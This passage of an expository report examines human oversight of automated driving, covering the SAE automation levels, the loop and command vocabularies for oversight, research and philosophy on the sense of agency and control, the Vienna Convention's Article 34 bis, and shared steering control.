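# Human agency and human oversight in automated driving: in the loop, on the loop and in command

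## The driving task, the levels of automation and the three oversight designs

Automated driving is the use of software, sensors and actuators to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front to a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Systems between these two are already common. Global Times reported in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* that Chinese ministry figures from July 2026 showed a 70.5 percent penetration rate in passenger vehicles for systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises.

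People keep some control over all of these vehicles, but the kind of control varies. A person may drive with the software's help, watch it drive, take over when it signals, advise it from a distance, or decide whether it may drive at all. Engineers and policymakers sort these arrangements into three categories: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. These terms describe control, which differs from the sense of agency, a person's feeling of controlling her own actions and, through them, events in the world.

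### One motorway trip at four levels

Suppose a woman is driving to work on a motorway. Halfway there, the traffic thickens and a lorry ahead brakes hard. A few kilometres later, roadworks close her lane. What she has to do in each case depends on her car's level of automation. The levels run from 0 to 5 on a scale that SAE International, an association of transport engineers, first issued in 2014.

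At level 0 she does all the driving. Her car may warn her that it is drifting out of its lane, or brake by itself in an emergency, but this help is momentary and she is still driving throughout.

At level 2 the car keeps itself in the lane and holds its distance from the lorry at the same time, but she is still the driver. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE Update, 2022) states that drivers are driving whenever these features are on, even with their feet off the pedals, and that they must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires. So when the lorry brakes, she has to judge whether her car is slowing enough, and brake if it isn't. She also has to notice the roadworks herself, because she cannot count on an alert.

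At Level 3, the driver may take her eyes off the road while the system is driving. SAE (2022) gives the example of a "traffic jam chauffeur", a feature that drives in congestion. In the queue, the system steers, brakes for the lorry and watches the road, and she may read her messages. When the conditions for the feature end, for instance at the roadworks, the system issues a takeover request, a signal that she must resume driving. She may have only a few seconds to prepare, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles noted in *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*.

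At level 4 she could sleep through all of it. If the system can't handle the roadworks, the vehicle must stop safely without her help. She chose the destination and can ask the vehicle to stop early, but nobody expects her to drive.

### What counts as driving

The SAE scale is based on the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there. The task's scope follows a division that the psychologist John Michon proposed in 1985. Strategic decisions are about whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical decisions are about manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake a lorry. Operational decisions are the small corrections of wheel, accelerator and brake that carry out a manoeuvre. The dynamic driving task includes tactical and operational decisions but not strategic ones.

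*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, follows SAE in dividing the task further into two parts. The first is controlling the car's motion, both sideways (steering) and lengthways (speed). The second is detecting and responding to objects and events, such as the braking lorry, a pedestrian about to cross or a traffic light. The level 2 and level 3 trips differ in this second part, because at level 2 the system moves the car but the driver remains answerable for noticing things, while at level 3 the system has to notice them as well.

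The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. The jam chauffeur's domain is congestion, and it should not operate outside it. Fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves that system's domain. A person or the system must either continue driving or, if the trip cannot continue, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

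At level 1 the system handles steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both. At level 3 it performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain, and a person provides the fallback. At level 4 the system also provides the fallback. At level 5 it does all of this without a domain limit. According to Kommersant's Russian dossier *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, Waymo began the first level 4 taxi service in 2020, Honda became the first manufacturer to sell a level 3 car in 2021, and no system had reached level 5 by the start of 2026.

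SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) used names such as "Partial Driving Automation" for level 2 and "Conditional Driving Automation" for level 3, which tell drivers little about their duties. SAE's revision of the document (2026), issued in September, describes the levels in terms of the person's role. At level 2, the system helps with both steering and speed, while the driver must supervise constantly and step in when necessary. At level 3, driving is automated under defined conditions, but a person must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction, so the user may have to act without an alert. SAE warns that the new descriptions are not the definitions, which take up whole sections of the standard.

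SAE assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so the phrase "a level 3 car" is imprecise. The same car can be at level 2 on a country road and at level 3 in a traffic jam ten minutes later. Each level also sets out the role that the design expects a person to perform. In SAE's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver. The levels therefore describe the intended division of labour between the person and the system, and do not show whether the person is doing her share.

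Fernández Llorca and Gómez, drawing on work by Inagaki and Sheridan, list several weaknesses in the scale. The standard sets no requirements for changing safely from one level to another, leaves unclear what should happen when a level 3 user does not respond to a takeover request, and does not fix how much risk may remain in a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition does illustrate the case of the unresponsive user, with the vehicle stopping in its lane, but a car stopped in a live motorway lane is still in danger. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also consider level 5 somewhat ill-defined, because every real system will have some domain, so level 5 differs from level 4 only in the size of that domain. SAE's 2026 description partly addresses this by tying level 5 to "all conditions in which humans can drive", which is a limit of a kind. Despite these weaknesses, they conclude that the levels are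 a solid basis and should be improved rather than discarded.

### Two vocabularies for oversight

The SAE levels define who does which part of the driving. The loop phrases are meant to describe how a person oversees a system, and they come from at least two sources.

The first is European policy on artificial intelligence in general. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group of 52 members, including ethicists, lawyers, engineers, and people from companies and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Smuha (2019), the group's former coordinator, stresses in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Guidelines are voluntary. The first of their seven requirements is "human agency and oversight".

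The Guidelines name three ways of arranging oversight, and Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight* adopts their wording. Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human on the loop means that a person can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Human in command is the broadest. It means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in each situation. This includes deciding not to use the system and ensuring that people can override its decisions.

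The Expert Group held that the first design, in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". An automated driving system revises its steering and speed many times a second, and no person could approve each revision. If the system had to wait for approval, it would respond too late to other traffic. The Group also held that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs.

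The second vocabulary comes from research on human-machine interaction, much of it about robots and unmanned vehicles. Fernández Llorca and Gómez take their definitions from Nahavandi and from Hodicky and colleagues. A human is in the loop when the system carries out some tasks for a period and then waits for a person's commands before it continues. A human is on the loop when the system can carry out tasks completely and independently while a person monitors it and can intervene if it fails. A human is out of the loop when the system makes every decision itself, without a human operator.

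The two sets of definitions look alike but distinguish different things. The engineering definitions are based on whether the machine waits or continues when it receives no human command. The Expert Group's definitions are based on when a person can intervene, and they also cover design work and the system's effects on society. An engineer who rewrites the software after a bad month of test drives is exercising on-the-loop oversight in the Expert Group's sense, but she is neither in nor on the loop in the engineering sense.

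### The Joint Research Centre's mapping

Fernández Llorca and Gómez mapped the loop categories to the SAE levels. In the table below, the last two columns show their mapping, and the second and third summarise the division of work.

| SAE level | The system's part | The person's part | Person's role | Loop category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help | All of the driving | Driver | Human driver |
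| 1 | Steering or speed | The rest of the driving, with constant supervision | Assisted driver | In the loop |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watching the road, supervising, intervening | Assisted driver | In the loop |
| 3 | All driving within its domain | Resuming after a request or an evident malfunction | Backup driver | On the loop |
| 4 | All driving and fallback within its domain | No part in the driving | Passenger | Out of the loop |
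| 5 | All driving and fallback wherever humans can drive | No part in the driving | Passenger | Out of the loop |

The table is handy and is ordered logically, since each step down transfers one more piece of the task. But the table doesn't follow from the definitions printed beside it.

The table's clearest mismatch is at level 2, where it puts the driver in the loop. By the engineering definition she is on the loop, because she monitors the system and can intervene if it fails. The system steers and brakes continuously without waiting for commands, and on a quiet stretch of motorway the driver may only watch for minutes at a time. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, calls this driver a "human supervisor" and treats the whole safety problem as whether she can intervene effectively, which is the same problem that a person on the loop faces.

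There is some support for the table here, because a level 2 system does only part of the driving task, and the rest goes undone if the driver stops watching. In that sense the driving depends on her from moment to moment, as it would if she were steering. SAE (2016) described driving as several nested loops. Level 2 automates the innermost loop, which controls steering and speed with only limited detection of objects and events. Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops, but not the choice of whether, when and where to travel. On this account, the level 2 driver has left the innermost loop but remains in the next, so whether she is "in" or "on" the loop depends on which loop is meant.

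Level 3 fits its row better, though not perfectly. In the engineering definition, on-the-loop oversight consists of monitoring, but level 3 is meant to free the person from monitoring all the time. Fernández Llorca and Gómez argue that in practice the user's attention has to be almost permanent, because she must also react to failures that come without a request to intervene. If they are right, the level 3 user is closer to the level 2 driver than the table indicates.

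Passengers at levels 4 and 5 are out of the loop only for the driving task. They still control strategic matters by choosing the destination, changing the route and asking for a stop. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect that passengers may also control some tactical matters, for example by asking the vehicle not to overtake. They also suggest that a pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless car acts as a human on the loop, because the car changes its path in response. This stretches the term a long way, since the pedestrian influences the car without overseeing it.

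The table has no row for human in command. The Expert Group lists human in command as its third category, but the third engineering category is out of the loop, and the table uses the engineering set. The terms also overlap, since one engineering definition of on the loop describes the operator as being "in command" of the system. Human in command has no place on the scale because the scale is built on the dynamic driving task, which does not include deciding whether a city should admit driverless taxis or whether to use the jam chauffeur on a given morning.

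These disagreements about wording matter because people attach consequences to the levels. Fernández Llorca and Gómez, for example, assign the driver full responsibility at levels 1 and 2, shared responsibility at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5.

### Information and control

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor from most discussions of AI oversight. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to the practice of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without saying what the human does or whether it helps.

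Wilson and colleagues begin their argument with one of the earliest drawings of a control loop that includes a person, which appears in work by Sheridan and colleagues on the remote supervision of machines. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to actuators, and a person on an extended circuit can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. This is literally a loop, because the path returns to where it began. In everyday speech, however, being "kept in the loop" means receiving news, usually with no expectation of acting on it. Wilson and colleagues say that the two meanings have become confused, so a phrase that should mean that a person has control can describe someone who only receives information. They consider "on the loop" no better, because it usually means that a person could intervene but is not required to, and it conveys little about what happens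 in practice.

They also point out that the law can give organisations an incentive to add minimal human involvement. The EU's data protection law grants certain rights only where a decision rests "solely on automated processing", so an organisation that can show some human involvement, however slight, may escape the duty. Nor does adding a person guarantee a better result. They cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks.

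Wilson and colleagues write mainly about systems that sort, score or recommend, where no instruction flows back to the source of the data and so there is no real loop to be in. A car does have a loop, because its sensors, controller and actuators form the kind of circuit that Sheridan drew, and a driver with a working brake pedal is part of it. Their paper is also an argument rather than an experiment, and the studies of what people "in the loop" do all day are still only planned. But the distinction between information and control still applies to cars, and is more useful there than the prepositions "in" and "on". A level 3 user reading her messages has the controls within reach but lacks the information to use them well. Someone who gives remote assistance from a distant office, advising a driverless vehicle that continues to drive itself, may have the camera pictures but no way to brake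 the vehicle.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, propose a different distinction, between direct control, meaning how far the system depends on a person and whether that person can override it, and indirect control, meaning how far people can trust its performance. A vehicle with no steering wheel may offer almost no direct control and still be subject to a great deal of indirect control through design rules and testing. This distinction does not match the division between the loop terms, and it explains why "in command" fits poorly with them, because much of what a person in command does is indirect.

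This report gives the loop terms fixed meanings because they are too well established in law and engineering to avoid. "Human in the loop" means that driving depends on a person's continuous action or supervision. A level 2 driver is therefore in the loop even when she only watches, as in the Joint Research Centre's table, because part of the driving task is no longer done if she stops watching. The Expert Group defines the term more strictly, as human intervention in every decision cycle, and the report says so wherever it uses that meaning. "Human on the loop" means that the system drives by itself while a person monitors it or stands ready, and can intervene. The level 3 user is the standard case. "Human out of the loop" means that the system makes all driving decisions and no person is expected to intervene. "Human in command" means that people oversee a system's overall activity and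 effects and decide when, how and whether to use it. This is possible at any SAE level. For example, a passenger may be asleep in a level 4 vehicle that a city council can order off the road.

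## The sense of agency and how it differs from control

Whether a driver counts as in the loop or on the loop depends on what she can do to the car, not on how much control she feels. She can feel more control than she has, or less. Suppose a lane-keeping system steers a car round a long bend while the driver's hands rest on the wheel. Her hands move with the wheel and the car follows the road as she wanted, so she may well feel that she is steering.

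In everyday talk, people often use "control" without distinguishing four things: feeling in control of the car, being able to guide it, causing an outcome such as a collision, and being responsible for that outcome, so that others may fairly hold the driver to account. These often occur together, but not always. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure and hits a parked car causes the damage without controlling anything, and few people would blame her. If a driver sees her car drifting towards a cyclist and does nothing, when a touch of the brake would prevent the collision, she is to blame even if the software did all the steering. Philosophers disagree over whether she also caused the collision, because she only failed to act.

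### Agency and ownership

Research on the sense of agency often starts from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's distinction between agency and ownership. *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (Gallagher, 2000) defines the sense of agency as the sense that I am the one causing or generating an action, and the sense of ownership as the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for example, that my body is moving, whether or not I moved it. When someone reaches for a cup, the two arise together and she cannot tell them apart. Involuntary movement separates them. If somebody pushes her from behind, she knows that the moving body is hers but has no sense of having started the movement. Hard automatic braking has the same effect on a driver, whose body is thrown against the seat belt without her having done anything.

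De Haan and de Bruin (2010), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, doubt that the two senses are so separate. They argue that each influences the other and that people experience blends of them. A driver whose hands rest on a wheel that turns by itself may well experience such a blend.

Gallagher's definition concerns the action, while Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines the sense of agency more broadly as "the feeling of control over actions and their consequences". Including consequences matters for driving because a driver cares far more about the car's path than the position of her hands. If the steering failed, she would still feel that she was moving the wheel, but once she noticed the failure, she would no longer feel that she was steering the car.

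Moore also warns that people's sense of agency is an unreliable guide to whether they are in control. In the 1960s the sociologist James Henslin watched cab drivers in St. Louis play craps, a dice game. They threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one, though the force of a throw could not produce the number they wanted. Pedestrians make a similar mistake with "placebo buttons". Moore cites a survey of crossings in New York, where most of the buttons did nothing because timers changed the lights. Few people who press them notice. He sees these errors as a side effect of a useful flexibility, which lets people feel in control of a keyboard without knowing what happens between the key and the letter on the screen. It also lets them feel in control of a button that has no effect.

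### The comparator model

One explanation of the sense of agency starts with how the brain controls movement. When a driver wants to turn the steering wheel slightly to the left, her brain represents the intended arm position and sends a command to her muscles. As her arms move, her brain uses sensory feedback to compare their actual position with the intended one and corrects any difference.

Feedback alone would make this process slow, because she would discover each error only after making it. According to the comparator model, the brain therefore also uses a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to predict how the arms will move and what she will see and feel. It compares this prediction with the wanted state, which allows it to correct an error before it happens. It also compares the prediction with the actual feedback, and this comparison produces the sense of agency. She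 feels that she made the movement if the two match, and that she did not if they differ.

Unlike Moore, Gallagher traces the sense of agency to a comparison made before any feedback arrives, between what the person intends and what the efference copy predicts. In his account, a match with the later feedback gives only the sense of ownership, so a person could lack the sense of agency over a movement that turned out exactly as she intended. Gallagher uses this to explain why some patients with schizophrenia report that someone else is moving their limbs.

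Much of the evidence for the model comes from studies of touch, which Evangelou (2024) reviews in *Investigating the effects of mid-air haptics on the sense of agency*, a thesis on touchless controls. Blakemore and colleagues found that people's own touch tickles them less than the same touch from an external source, which fits the idea that the brain subtracts what it has predicted. Patients with delusions of control, in contrast, can tickle themselves. Voss and colleagues delayed a movement that a person was about to make by applying a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, the brain area that sends commands to the muscles. A touch during the delay felt weaker even though the hand had not yet moved, which suggests that the weakening depends on the command and not on the movement.

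The model explains the sense of agency over arm movements better than over a car's movements. When a driver taps the indicator and the car changes lane by itself, her motor command specifies only the tap, and the accompanying prediction covers little of what the car then does. If she feels that she herself changed lane, that feeling must have some other source.

### Apparent mental causation

Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. For this to happen, the thought must come shortly before the action (priority), it must fit the action (consistency), and no other cause may be apparent (exclusivity). They ask the reader to imagine looking at a branch on a windless day and repeatedly thinking that it is about to move, just before it does. Anyone would begin to feel that they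 were moving it. The impression would vanish if the branch moved before the thought, or if a lumberjack came into view behind it.

The theory predicts that if a driver thinks it is time to overtake, and a second later her automated car pulls out on its own, she will feel some authorship of the manoeuvre. She should feel less if the dashboard announced the software's decision first.

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with an experiment modelled on the Ouija board. Each of 51 students sat opposite a collaborator of the experimenters who posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty small objects from the children's book *I Spy*. They were to stop about every thirty seconds and then rate, on a line, how far they had intended the stop, from "I allowed the stop to happen" to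 "I intended to make the stop". Through headphones, the student heard occasional words, such as "swan", and music that signalled when to stop.

On most trials the accomplice let the student decide where to stop. On four trials the accomplice, following instructions over the headphones, forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The student heard the name of that object thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

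On average, students rated the forced stops as 52 percent intended, close to the 56 percent they gave to the stops they were free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the words alone drew students towards the objects, since students might then have helped to produce the forced stops. On the free trials, the cursor stopped on average 7.60 centimetres from an object the student had just heard named, compared with 7.83 centimetres when the word named something not in the picture, a difference that chance could easily produce.

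The evidence for this well-known result is limited. The accomplice sometimes could not force the stop, so each of the four timings had only 27 to 40 usable responses, and only eight students supplied all four. The students were also moving the board themselves, so they may have been claiming their real share in a joint movement rather than authorship of something another person had done alone. A later experiment by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, which Evangelou describes, removed that ambiguity. The participant stood before a mirror, wearing a cloak that hid her arms, while an experimenter behind her put his own arms where hers would have been and made gestures. She reported more control over his hands when she had heard the name of each gesture just before he made it.

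People also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Wheatley report a study by Wegner and Fuller in which students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top of theirs. The students heard easy questions and had to press the answer they sensed in the other person's muscles, but the other person had heard no questions. The students answered 87 percent of the questions correctly, so the knowledge and the key presses were their own, yet they credited the other person with 37 percent of the influence.

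Wegner drew a much larger conclusion, that unconscious processes produce both thoughts and actions, and that people are wrong to believe their conscious thoughts cause what they do. These experiments do not establish that, because they show only that the feeling of agency can be wrong in situations designed to confuse it, and it could still be right most of the time. Wegner also suggested that the experience of will may influence moral life more than the truth about what causes behaviour. Nahmias (2002) objected that Wegner could not consistently hold both views, since accepting his theory would threaten people's conception of themselves as free and responsible. The evidence is good enough to support the narrower conclusion that a court cannot determine whether a driver controlled her car by asking her how it felt.

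### Feeling and judgement

The two theories may describe different stages of the same process. In 2008 Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen distinguished the *feeling* of agency from the *judgement* of agency. As Moore explains it, the feeling is a background sense of control that accompanies voluntary movement while one is thinking about something else, and it depends on sensory and motor signals. The judgement is an explicit conclusion about who performed an action, and it draws on beliefs and context. The two can disagree. If something unexpected happens when a person acts alone in a room, the mismatch weakens her feeling of agency, but she may still conclude that she must have done it because nobody else was there.

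Similarly, when a driver turns the wheel on ice and the car slides straight on, she immediately loses the feeling of control. A moment later she may judge, correctly, that she caused the slide by braking too late. With automation, feeling and judgment can conflict in the opposite way, when everything feels normal and only a dashboard icon shows her that the software is steering.

Moore and his colleagues combine the two accounts in a "cue integration" theory, which holds that the brain draws on several sources of information about who did what and gives most weight to the most reliable. Moore's evidence is an experiment in which pressing a key sometimes produced a tone. When the tone was very likely to follow, people's sense of when they had pressed the key shifted towards the tone, even on trials when no tone came. When the tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only if the tone occurred.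 The shift therefore depended on the outcome only when prediction was weak. Moore says the theory still needs to be examined more thoroughly.

### How researchers measure it

The shift in the perceived time of the key press is one of several indirect measures of the sense of agency. Researchers need indirect measures because people barely notice this sense while their actions go as planned, so when asked about it, they may answer from a theory instead of from experience.

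Ratings are still the most direct method. An experimenter may ask how much control a person felt, or whether the moving hand on a screen was their own. In one study that Moore describes, participants tapped their fingers inside a glove and watched a slightly delayed video of the movement. The experimenters told them that the hand might at times be someone else's. It was always their own, but their judgements switched between self and other. Because ratings are easy to understand, they are open to demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

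Researchers can use sensory attenuation, the effect behind the tickling result, to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. If people perceive the effects of their own actions as weaker than the same effects from an outside source, the degree of weakening may indicate how far they register the action as theirs. The method has a limitation for research on drivers, who steer mainly by sight. Schwarz et al. (2018) describe the evidence for attenuation in vision as surprisingly sparse and ambiguous.

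The most widely used indirect measure is intentional binding, which Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) discovered in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine participants watched a clock whose single hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. In the simplest trials, one event occurred and the participant reported where the clock hand had been at that moment. The event was a key press made at a time the participant chose, a tone, or a hand twitch that the experimenters caused with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex. As a control, they also applied the pulse to a part of the brain where it produced a click but no movement. In the remaining trials, the tone followed the press, twitch or click by a quarter of a second, and the participant reported the time of one of the two events. Haggard and colleagues then calculated how far the perceived time of each event had shifted from its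 perceived time when it occurred alone. The last column of the table combines the two shifts.

| First event | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone | Change in the perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

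Participants perceived an action and its effect as closer together in time when they acted voluntarily, and as further apart when the pulse moved their hands. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects and so helps construct a coherent experience of agency.

In a second experiment, twelve students pressed the key and heard the tone 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. When the delay was the same throughout a block of trials, they perceived the tone as occurring 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds too early, respectively. When the delays came in random order, the shift was only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and disappeared at the longer ones. Binding therefore depends on the effect following the action promptly and predictably.

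### Does binding measure agency or causality?

Haggard and colleagues inferred whether participants felt in control from the difference between the press and twitch conditions, rather than asking them. Those conditions differed in more than intention. The twitch was a surprise, as the researchers acknowledged. Participants may also have felt that the press, but not the twitch, caused the tone.

Another possible explanation is that the brain draws together in time and space any events it takes to have a common cause, in which case intention would play no special part (NeuroBanter, *Intentional binding without intentional action*, 2019). Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested this in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button, passively watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. A tone followed, and they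 estimated the interval. Their estimates were equally compressed whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and less compressed when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up, participants reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched. Binding therefore stayed the same while the reported sense of agency changed, which is hard to explain if binding measures the sense of agency.

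People who judge a random mixture of short and long intervals tend to drift towards the middle of the range. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that this could have hidden a real difference, so they repeated the experiment with 26 participants and presented each length of interval in a separate block. The true intervals averaged 467 milliseconds. Participants estimated 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when they watched the hand press it. Acting now compressed time more than watching did, by 64 milliseconds.

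Wiesing and Zimmermann then returned to the random order, expecting the difference between acting and watching to shrink, but acting again produced more compression. A direct replication also failed to reproduce the original findings. These results are strong evidence against the claim that intention adds nothing to binding. They also weaken Wiesing and Zimmermann's own explanation, since the random order should have brought the earlier pattern back, so nobody has yet explained why Suzuki and colleagues found what they did. Several older studies suggest that causality may also contribute to binding. A researcher who finds stronger binding in one car than in another therefore has some evidence about the drivers' sense of agency, but she should also ask the drivers about it and compare them with people who see the same events without acting. The drivers' answers won't be conclusive, since Evangelou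 notes that ratings and indirect measures agree only some of the time, perhaps because ratings capture the judgement of agency and binding captures the feeling.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

None of these measures can establish whether a person *has* control, which requires an account of what control is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a simple one in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He argued that the things people do differ from the things that merely happen in their bodies because people guide their actions while they are going on. Many philosophers had defined an action as a movement with the right kind of mental cause, but Frankfurt thought they were wrong to focus on what came before the movement.

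Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. The driver is content with the speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively. On this account, control does not require causing the motion or having any particular feeling.

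The account fits a person who supervises a level 2 car well. If she is watching the road, ready to brake and able to do so in time, she guides the car even if she touches nothing for ten minutes. If she is absorbed in her phone, she is not prepared to intervene. If the software swerves a second before an impact, she may be fully prepared and still unable to do anything useful. A level 3 user who is reading her messages, as the design permits, does not guide the car at that moment, though she may be able to after a takeover request.

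Gravity is steady, so Frankfurt's coasting driver knows what the car will do if he leaves it alone. Someone supervising driving software has to anticipate how it will react to its own interpretation of the road before she can tell whether she needs to intervene. The same alertness therefore gives her less control than it gives him. Frankfurt's phrase "more or less effectively" also does not specify how much delay or error is compatible with guidance, which is a question for experiments on how fast people can intervene.

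### The dual-control car

The main example in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) is a learner driver, Sally, whose car has a second set of controls for the instructor. She turns right, and the instructor lets her because he wants the car to go right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, he would have taken over and steered the car to the right himself.

Sally steers the car, but she cannot make it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza say that she has guidance control but lacks regulative control. Guidance control means, roughly, that the action comes from the person's own way of making decisions, and that this process responds to reasons. It would sometimes lead her to act differently if she had good reason to. Regulative control also includes the power to make things go differently. They argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control,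 so if Sally's choice to turn right was reckless, the instructor's unused power to force the same turn does not excuse her.

Ordinary drivers of modern cars are in Sally's position. Suppose a driver brakes for a lorry in a car whose emergency system would have stopped it anyway. She could not have caused a collision by failing to brake, but she still stopped the car herself.

A person who only watches is in the instructor's seat. The software steers, but she can override it. Her position is odd in Fischer and Ravizza's terms because they treat regulative control as an addition to guidance, and she seems to have the extra power without the guidance. Frankfurt would say that she guides the car by letting it continue. The disagreement narrows when we consider her decision to leave the controls alone. An attentive supervisor sees the lorry, judges that the car is slowing enough, and keeps her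 foot off the pedal. She would have pressed it if she had seen a reason to. Because her restraint responds to reasons, she guides that restraint, and the car's path depends on it. If she has stopped paying attention, her inaction doesn't respond to anything on the road, and she has no control at that moment on either account.

Now suppose that she is attentive but doesn't know that the brake pedal has failed. She still decides, for good reasons, not to press it. She no longer controls the car's path, because the car would go on as before whatever she decided. But, like the pedestrian with the placebo button, she feels exactly as she would if the pedal worked.

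Responsibility for a crash also depends on more than control at that moment. Fischer and Ravizza accept that a responsible person must know enough about what she is doing, and that responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control when the car leaves the road, but she may have known before setting out that she was too tired to drive. Theories of meaningful human control build on the ideas of responding to reasons and looking back to earlier choices.

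The table applies Frankfurt's test, so that a person has control if she is ready to intervene and placed to do so effectively.

| | She has control | She does not have control |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels in control** | She steers round a bend by hand on a dry road, and the car follows. | She supervises a level 2 car close behind a lorry, sure that she could stop in time, but the gap is too short. |
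| **She does not feel in control** | She supervises a level 2 car on an empty road and feels like a passenger, but she is watching, and the car would slow as soon as she braked. | She is asleep in the back of a driverless taxi. |

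## Human in the loop: the driver steers or supervises all the time

A driver in the loop either steers the car herself, perhaps with a motor assisting her, or watches the road while software steers. The first reason to keep her there is that she can catch situations the software misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving system mishandles one dangerous situation in a thousand, and that an attentive driver fails to rescue one in a hundred of those. Together they fail once in 100,000 dangerous situations, a hundred times less often than the software alone. This works even if she is not the better driver, as long as she notices things the software doesn't, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

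Steering every day keeps a driver in practice, and continuous engagement keeps her aware of the road. When a tyre bursts, she already knows how wet the road is and which lane is free, while a person who has been reading has to find this out first. The arrangement also leaves little doubt about who was driving, because one known person had the controls and the duty to watch. Whether she deserves the blame for a software error is a separate question.

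### The Vienna Convention and Article 34 bis

For decades traffic law was written for vehicles with a human driver. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), or Vienna Convention, came into force in 1977. Its Article 8 requires that every moving vehicle have a driver and that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". According to *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a proposal from the international carmakers' association OICA, the second rule had by then raised doubts about ordinary driver assistance. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* describes one narrow reading of "driver" in which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts, so some automated vehicles have no driver.

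The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the negotiations on international vehicle and traffic rules. In its *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a new Article 34 bis. The article "deems" the requirement for a driver satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical rules and with national law on its operation. It does this without declaring the software to be a driver. The article has effect only in the territory where those national rules apply, so no country has to admit driverless cars because its neighbour does. According to United Nations records, the amendment was formally proposed in January 2021 and accepted in January 2022.

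Article 34 bis applies only to systems that do all the real-time work of driving. The explanatory memorandum UNECE published with the proposal excludes systems that merely influence how a person drives. A level 2 car therefore still needs a driver in the original sense, no matter how well it steers.

### Shared control: two torques on one wheel

Engineers can keep that driver physically involved by letting her and the software steer at the same time. In haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the software has calculated, and the driver feels this through her hands.

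*Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a system in which the driver and a motor steer together. The steering wheel responds to the sum of three torques, or turning forces: the driver's, the motor's guidance, and the aligning torque from the tyres, which pulls the wheel back towards straight ahead. The software calculates the guidance from two points on the road ahead. The motor could deliver 70 newton metres (N·m), but the researchers capped the guidance at 5 N·m, and a driver could overrule it at any time by turning harder.

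Suppose a driver wants to move into the lane on her left. The numbers are again invented, and torque to the left is positive. The tyres pull the wheel back with −3 N·m, and the motor adds −2 N·m because the software is still following the old lane. She has to apply 5 N·m to hold the wheel where she wants it, since 5 − 2 − 3 = 0. She can tell from the resistance that the software is steering for the old lane.

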